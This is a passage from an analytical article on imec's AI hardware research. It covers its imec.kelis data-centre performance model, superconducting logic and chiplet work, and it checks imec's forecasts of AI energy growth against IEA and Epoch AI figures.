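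Van den hove has proposed going further with "supercells", stacked blocks of computing and memory that a network on the chip could connect in different ways. A manufacturer could then adapt the hardware to a new type of AI without designing a new chip. This flexibility would take extra energy, because the network has to move data between blocks and a given AI model may leave some of them idle, as small neural networks do with DIANA's analog core. Supercells are still a concept, so nobody can measure the extra energy yet. Imec's reference process for silicon interposers is a more tangible result of its chiplet work, although it covers only the base on which the chiplets sit.

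CMOS 2.0 is imec's name for splitting one processor into several stacked layers, each with the type of transistor that suits its task. Optical links, which send data between chips as light, are for connections outside the package. In *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training*, Kundu, Guo and colleagues (2024) estimated that eight GPUs running one 13-billion-weight model spend 1.6 times as long communicating as reading memory, and suggested optical networks as a remedy.

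### Imec.kelis, a model of AI data centres

The model behind that estimate, then called Optimus, became imec.kelis. Wiley Industry News (2025) reported in November 2025 that companies could license it from early 2026. A user describes a language model and a data centre, and imec.kelis calculates within seconds how long training or inference would take. Imec lists four parts:

1. A task-graph analyser breaks the language model down into its calculations, mainly matrix multiplications.
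2. A parallelism mapper divides these calculations among the processors.
3. A "roofline" model estimates the time for each calculation. It compares the time needed for the arithmetic with the time needed to move the data at each level of memory, and uses the longer of the two.
4. A communication library estimates how long the processors take to exchange results.

Llama 2 13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, shows how the third part works. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up 26 gigabytes. Nvidia's A100 GPU reads 1.9 terabytes a second, so reading the weights takes at least 13.7 milliseconds per token, or 2.7 seconds for 200 tokens. Nvidia reported 3.9 seconds. Imec's model predicted 4.3 seconds because it also accounts for real programs not using the full memory bandwidth.

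For the fourth part, Kundu and colleagues use standard formulas. If N processors in a ring each hold K bytes of partial results and need the total, the exchange takes

2K(N − 1) ÷ (N × bandwidth) + 2 × delay × (N − 1)

With eight processors, the second term adds 14 delays. A tree-shaped exchange reduces this to six, which matters in inference because the messages are short.

#### How accurate it is

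Imec says that imec.kelis has a worst-case error of 12% on Nvidia A100 and H100 systems. The 2024 paper compares predictions with published running times because the team could not run large-scale training itself. In 11 training cases, with 8 to 3,072 A100 GPUs, the error was at most 9.5%. In 22 inference cases, it averaged 6.5% and reached 12.9%, slightly above the 12% maximum. *RAPID-LLM*, a similar model from outside imec, has a mean error of 10.0% over a wider set of 124 cases, so this figure is not directly comparable with imec's.

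Small errors in a model's predictions can still lead to a wrong decision. For Llama 2 7B, Nvidia reported that going from four to eight H100 GPUs cut the running time from 924 to 828 milliseconds. Imec's model was within 9% of both times, but it predicted an increase, from 869 to 899 milliseconds. Kundu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their simplified treatment of the network.

#### Forecasts for future hardware

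The 12% figure is even less informative about hardware that nobody has built. Imec's specification sheet lists the V100, A100 and H100 GPUs as validated, but not the newer H200 and B200, or HBM4 memory. It labels the feature for exploring future manufacturing generations "experimental".

The model takes speed and bandwidth from data sheets for existing GPUs, but researchers have to guess them for future ones. Kundu and colleagues projected training times over seven manufacturing generations, from 12 nanometres to 1 nanometre, and assumed that power improves by a factor of 1.3 at each step. They call this assumption optimistic. Over six steps, the total improvement is a factor of 4.8, compared with 3.0 if each step improves power by a factor of 1.2. Researchers can't determine which assumption is right by comparing the model with an A100. Kundu and colleagues guessed too low for memory bandwidth.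 They gave a future processor with HBM4 3.3 terabytes a second, less than half of what Nvidia's B200 already reaches with older memory.

The projections are more convincing about bottlenecks than about exact times. Training became much faster as the manufacturing process shrank to about 5 nanometres, then hardly improved because first memory and then the network limited it. For inference, an A100 with faster memory came close to an H100, which has three times the A100's computing speed. If that is right, smaller transistors alone will do little for language models, which supports imec's work on memory and connections.

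None of these tests concerns energy. In 2024, Kundu and colleagues still listed an energy model as future work. In a brochure, imec now says that the tool also evaluates power, area and cost, but the 2024 paper it cites checks only running times.

### Superconducting logic

Superconducting logic could save the most energy but is the furthest from use. Its wires have no electrical resistance, so they carry current without heating up. Its switches are Josephson junctions, each made of two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. Electrons cross the barrier without a voltage up to a critical current. Above that current, the junction produces a brief voltage pulse, and circuits can use the presence or absence of a pulse as a 1 or a 0.

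The energy of one pulse is roughly the critical current multiplied by a constant of nature, 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds. For a junction with a critical current of 100 microamperes, that is 0.0002 femtojoules. This is very little energy, but a multiplication needs many junctions, so each operation uses much more.

The circuits work only at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C). Even an ideal refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin would need (300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 joules to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones need several times more. In 2024, imec's engineers estimated that the circuits could use about 100 times less energy than the most efficient conventional chips. If the refrigerator uses 300 joules per joule removed, the circuits themselves must use 30,000 times less energy than conventional ones to achieve a hundredfold saving after cooling.

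Cooling also takes power when the computer is idle, because heat still leaks into the cold chamber. Suppose this takes 10 kilowatts, and a conventional chip uses 1 picojoule per operation. The superconducting computer then starts to save energy at about 10,000 trillion operations a second, the peak speed of four or five B200 processors. The technology therefore makes sense for data centres but not for phones or sensors.

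By 2024, imec had made and measured the basic components: superconducting wires, Josephson junctions and capacitors. The hundredfold saving comes from a model of a complete computer, and those measurements leave much of the model untested. Memory is the largest uncertainty. Superconducting memory stores far less data than DRAM in the same space, so a large language model would still need DRAM for its weights. With HBM4 and 100 users sharing each weight, moving data takes 0.12 picojoules per operation. Cutting the energy used for arithmetic from 1 picojoule to 0.01 would then reduce the total from 1.12 picojoules to 0.13, a saving of less than ninefold.

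## Imec's warnings and forecasts compared with the record

Since at least 2021, imec's leaders have warned that AI's energy use is growing too fast, usually while presenting imec's hardware as part of the solution. In an article imec published on 15 February 2021, Jo De Boeck, who oversees imec's strategy, called the constant running of trained models "unsustainable" and asked for energy labels on AI applications, like those on household appliances.

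De Boeck relied on a University of Massachusetts calculation that training one language model emitted 284 tonnes of CO2, and he expected inference to outweigh training after about a million uses. That implies 284 grams of CO2 per use, or about 570 watt-hours if generating a kilowatt-hour emits 500 grams. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a free chatbot needs only about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message. At that rate, inference would overtake training after roughly a billion answers instead of a million. De Boeck's figure was far too low, but he was right to worry about inference, because ChatGPT alone now has about a billion weekly users, who would pass a billion answers within a week.

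Later warnings were broader:

- In February 2023, imec expected the need for computing to double every six months "from now on".
- In May 2024, Anna and Quentin Herr, who led imec's work on superconducting logic, wrote in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that computing would take almost 50% of the world's electric power by 2040. Climateer Invest's *As The Amount Of Electricity Required By Data Centers Heads Toward Half* (2024) reproduces the passage.
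- In May 2025, Van den hove wrote on the website of imec that AI was already an energy consumer "comparable in size to Japan". He also warned of "stranded assets", meaning chips that no longer suit the newest AI by the time they are ready.
- On 30 September 2025, he told a briefing in Leuven that without better technology, energy use would grow exponentially, "which clearly is not sustainable", according to IO+'s *AI's energy wall* (2025).

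### Doubling every six months

The 2023 forecast implies a growth rate for energy use:

growth in energy use = growth in computing ÷ growth in energy efficiency

Doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year. If the efficiency of chips doubles every two years, it grows 1.41-fold a year, so energy use grows about 2.8-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.41). The assumption about efficiency is sound, because the best AI chips have become about 40% more efficient each year, according to *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

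Imec's forecast for computing was less accurate. It was too low for its first year and too high after that. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 led a surge in sales. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

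Two other sources provide data for checking Imec's claims about energy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 large AI systems, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates how much electricity data centres use. The 2025 growth rates come from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

| Growth per year | Computing | Efficiency | Energy or power |
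|---|---|---|---|
| Imec's 2023 forecast | 4-fold | 1.41-fold (assumed) | 2.8-fold (calculated) |
| AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold (calculated) |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.34-fold | 2-fold |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | – | – | 1.5-fold |
| All data centres, 2025 | – | – | 1.17-fold |

The IEA's figures are lower partly because they cover electricity use, while the figures for chips and supercomputers cover equipment, which may have to wait for a grid connection and doesn't always run at full power. By any of these measures, energy use has grown much more slowly than imec's forecast implies. Over three years, 2.8-fold annual growth multiplies energy use by 22, compared with 6 for 1.8-fold growth and 3.4 for 1.5-fold growth.

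Imec probably took its six-month doubling time from the largest training runs. The Herrs wrote that the computing used to train the largest models had doubled roughly every six months for more than a decade, and Epoch AI finds slightly faster growth since 2020, about fivefold a year. But imec's roadmap applied the six-month rate to computing in general, and a single training run uses only some of the world's AI chips.

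Van den hove is right that growth at imec's rate would be unsustainable. If AI had used 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 2.8-fold annual growth would bring it to about 18,000 TWh in 2030. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). Shortages are likely to slow such growth long before AI uses most of the world's electricity. The IEA already reports shortages of grid connections, chips and high-bandwidth memory, and expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

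Forecasters disagree about how much these shortages will matter. In April 2026, the IEA expected data centres of all kinds to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, and consumption at AI-focused centres to triple. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported that by November the IEA's figure was roughly 1,000 TWh under current policies. Ostrovsky calculates that if present trends continue, AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Running at full power all year, they would use 876 TWh, nearly as much as the IEA expects for all data centres worldwide. Imec's warnings fit Ostrovsky's extrapolation better than they fit the IEA's forecast.

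### Japan and the year 2040

Van den hove's comparison with Japan closely resembles one the IEA had made a month earlier. The agency forecast that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, "slightly more than Japan's total electricity consumption today", as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported. The IEA's *Artificial intelligence* repeats the comparison with the newer figure of 950 TWh. Van den hove applied the comparison to AI alone and to the present, but the IEA's figures are for 2030 and cover all data centres, including those that store files or run websites.

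In 2025, all data centres used about half as much electricity as Japan. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of that year. Even if they had run at that level all year, they would have used 263 TWh, or 28% of Japan's consumption. Their actual use was lower, because much of this capacity was added during the year.

The 2040 forecast is harder to trace. The Herrs attributed it to "scientists" without naming any, and added that it predated the boom in generative AI. Quentin Herr also gave no source when he told Semiconductor Digest that half of the world's energy would go toward computing by 2040. He said "energy" where the article had "electric power". That makes the claim several times larger, since electricity is less than a quarter of the energy people use. Koomey and Masanet complain in *Understanding AI Energy Use*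 that many recent assessments of AI's effects "lack rigor", and the 2040 forecast is open to the same criticism because its method is unknown.

If world electricity use keeps growing at its 2025 rate of 3% a year, it will reach about 44,600 TWh in 2040. To meet the forecast on their own, data centres would have to use half of that, so their use would have to grow 46-fold from 485 TWh, or 29% a year for fifteen years. At their 2025 growth rate of 17%, they would reach about 11% of world use. Phones, office computers and networks would add to this, and growth may speed up as AI takes a larger share of data centres. But the IEA's forecast for 2030 implies slower data-centre growth, about 14% a year.

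Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but the IEA expects them to account for almost half of the growth in electricity demand in the United States up to 2030, and more than half in Japan.

### More efficient software and rising demand

AI becomes more efficient through better chips, but also through methods that get the same result from fewer calculations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates this second gain at about sixfold a year. De Boeck had already written in 2021 that removing unimportant weights from a network cuts its calculations by 30 to 50%, and that optimising the model in several ways can save more than 90% of the power without changing the hardware.

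The IEA, drawing partly on AI companies' published figures, estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, finds that estimates for a typical text question converge on about 0.3 watt-hours. That is half of Ostrovsky's figure, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. According to the IEA, answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use.

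Whether these gains refute imec's warning depends on what "computing need" means. If it means the number of tasks, and tasks stay equally difficult, energy use would fall by about half every year, because fourfold growth divided by 1.41 for chips and 6 for software gives 0.47. If it means the number of calculations, software gains are already included, because a more efficient program needs fewer calculations. Epoch AI's 2.5-fold growth figure is about calculations, since it measures the capacity of chips. AI companies have therefore used the software gains to do more work, and their total energy use has kept rising.

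Some of this extra work comes from more demanding tasks. The IEA estimates that generating video, reasoning at length or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. If the energy per task falls tenfold a year, switching to a task that needs a thousand times more energy cancels three years of progress. Major AI providers also reported that their active users tripled in a year, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

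A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. In the extreme case, known as Jevons' paradox, total consumption rises. IO+'s *Watt Matters in AI* (2025) reports that the paradox came up at an Eindhoven conference on AI's energy use in late 2025, where Koen van den Berg of Nvidia said that efficiency was improving rapidly but usage was growing even faster. His remark is consistent with a rebound but doesn't prove one, since people might have used AI more because it got better, even if it had not become cheaper.

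A strong rebound would also weaken imec's case for its own hardware, because a better chip would make computing cheaper and so raise demand too. Even without a rebound, a single improvement can offset growth for only a limited time. At 1.8-fold annual growth, the hundredfold saving that imec's engineers estimate for superconducting computers would offset about eight years of growth. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year, efficiency would also have to improve 2.5-fold every year to keep energy use level, compared with 1.4-fold now.

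Raw computing power may, however, understate how much chips are improving. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference suggests that newer chips do more useful work per unit of computing capacity, probably in part because they have faster memory and connections. This supports imec's emphasis on memory.

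Van den hove's warning about stranded chips has not come true so far. He told AI companies that designing their own chips was risky and, for most of them, uneconomical, Vifflin reported for Reuters. But Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Google's custom chips shipped through its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Computing is in short supply, so even older chips are still in use. A change in the type of AI, such as a shift to the continual learning that Van den hove expects, would be the real test of his warning, but continual learning has not yet displaced large language models.

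Imec has a financial interest in these warnings, because it earns most of its income by developing the kind of hardware it recommends. At the September 2025 briefing, it presented a €2.5 billion investment in tools and new cleanrooms. The errors in its growth forecast after 2023 and in the comparison with Japan made the problem look larger. But the IEA and Epoch AI, which don't develop chips, also find that AI's energy use is growing fast. Some of De Boeck's advice didn't favour imec's business, since energy labels and better software would help no matter who made the chips. In April 2026, the IEA was still asking technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically.

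### From imec's test chips to products

When imec presented its analog test chip AnIA in July 2020, Hiren Majmudar, a vice president at its partner GlobalFoundries, told eeNews Europe that production of such chips would start in late 2020 or early 2021. He expected the mass market to follow by 2022 at the latest. GlobalFoundries planned to offer analog in-memory computing as part of its 22-nanometre process.

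Imec's own line of analog chips didn't meet that schedule. In 2022, AnIA's successor, DIANA, was still a research chip shown at a scientific conference. By then, three of AnIA's designers, Stefan Cosemans, Ioannis Papistas and Bram Rooseleer, had left imec, and eeNews Europe attributed DIANA to Axelera AI, a Dutch start-up.

Axelera went on to sell the Metis processor, which uses digital in-memory computing. In *Metis AIPU*, Hager, Moons and colleagues (2024) report a speed of 209.6 trillion operations a second and an efficiency of 15 TOPS/W. Metis is barely more efficient than DIANA's digital core, which peaks at 14 TOPS/W, but it is about 1,500 times faster.

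Analog computing did save energy, so Axelera must have had another reason for its choice. According to eeNews Europe, DIANA ran the image network ResNet-20 at 14.4 TOPS/W with both cores and at 2.1 TOPS/W with the digital core alone, an almost sevenfold difference. (The first figure is about twice what the 2023 paper on DIANA gives for the whole chip.) The most likely reason is that a company with many customers must run networks that other people have trained, often with 8-bit weights, and analog circuits lose their advantage at about that precision.

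Axelera is aiming at the edge market that De Boeck described in 2021, when he argued that running AI on the device would save the energy used to send data to a data centre and back. Papistas made a similar case for Axelera at the Eindhoven conference in 2025. Axelera has brought imec's expertise to market, but without the analog circuits behind AnIA's 2,900 TOPS/W.

Imec wants more of its research to follow this route. Vandenameele said in January 2026 that imec should become a "true venture accelerator" that develops its start-ups further before they look for outside investors.

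One of them, Vertical Compute, places vertical data connections directly on top of the computing circuits. Van den hove wrote that this shortens the distance data must travel from centimetres to nanometres and saves up to 80% of the energy. He didn't specify the task, the chip used for comparison, or whether the saving applied to the whole system. Epoch AI estimates that graphics processors take only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, so an 80% saving on the processors alone would cut the data centre's use by about 32%, plus whatever it saved on cooling. An 80% saving across the whole data centre would offset less than three years of growth at 1.8-fold a year.

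Superconducting computers are further from the market. Anna Herr co-founded Snowcap Compute, a start-up in this field. Imec also works on the materials with the Jefferson Lab, an American physics laboratory, in a project funded by the US Department of Energy. Anne-Marie Valente-Feliciano, a physicist at the lab, told Semiconductor Digest that such computers would take a long time to develop and probably serve experiments and large data centres first.
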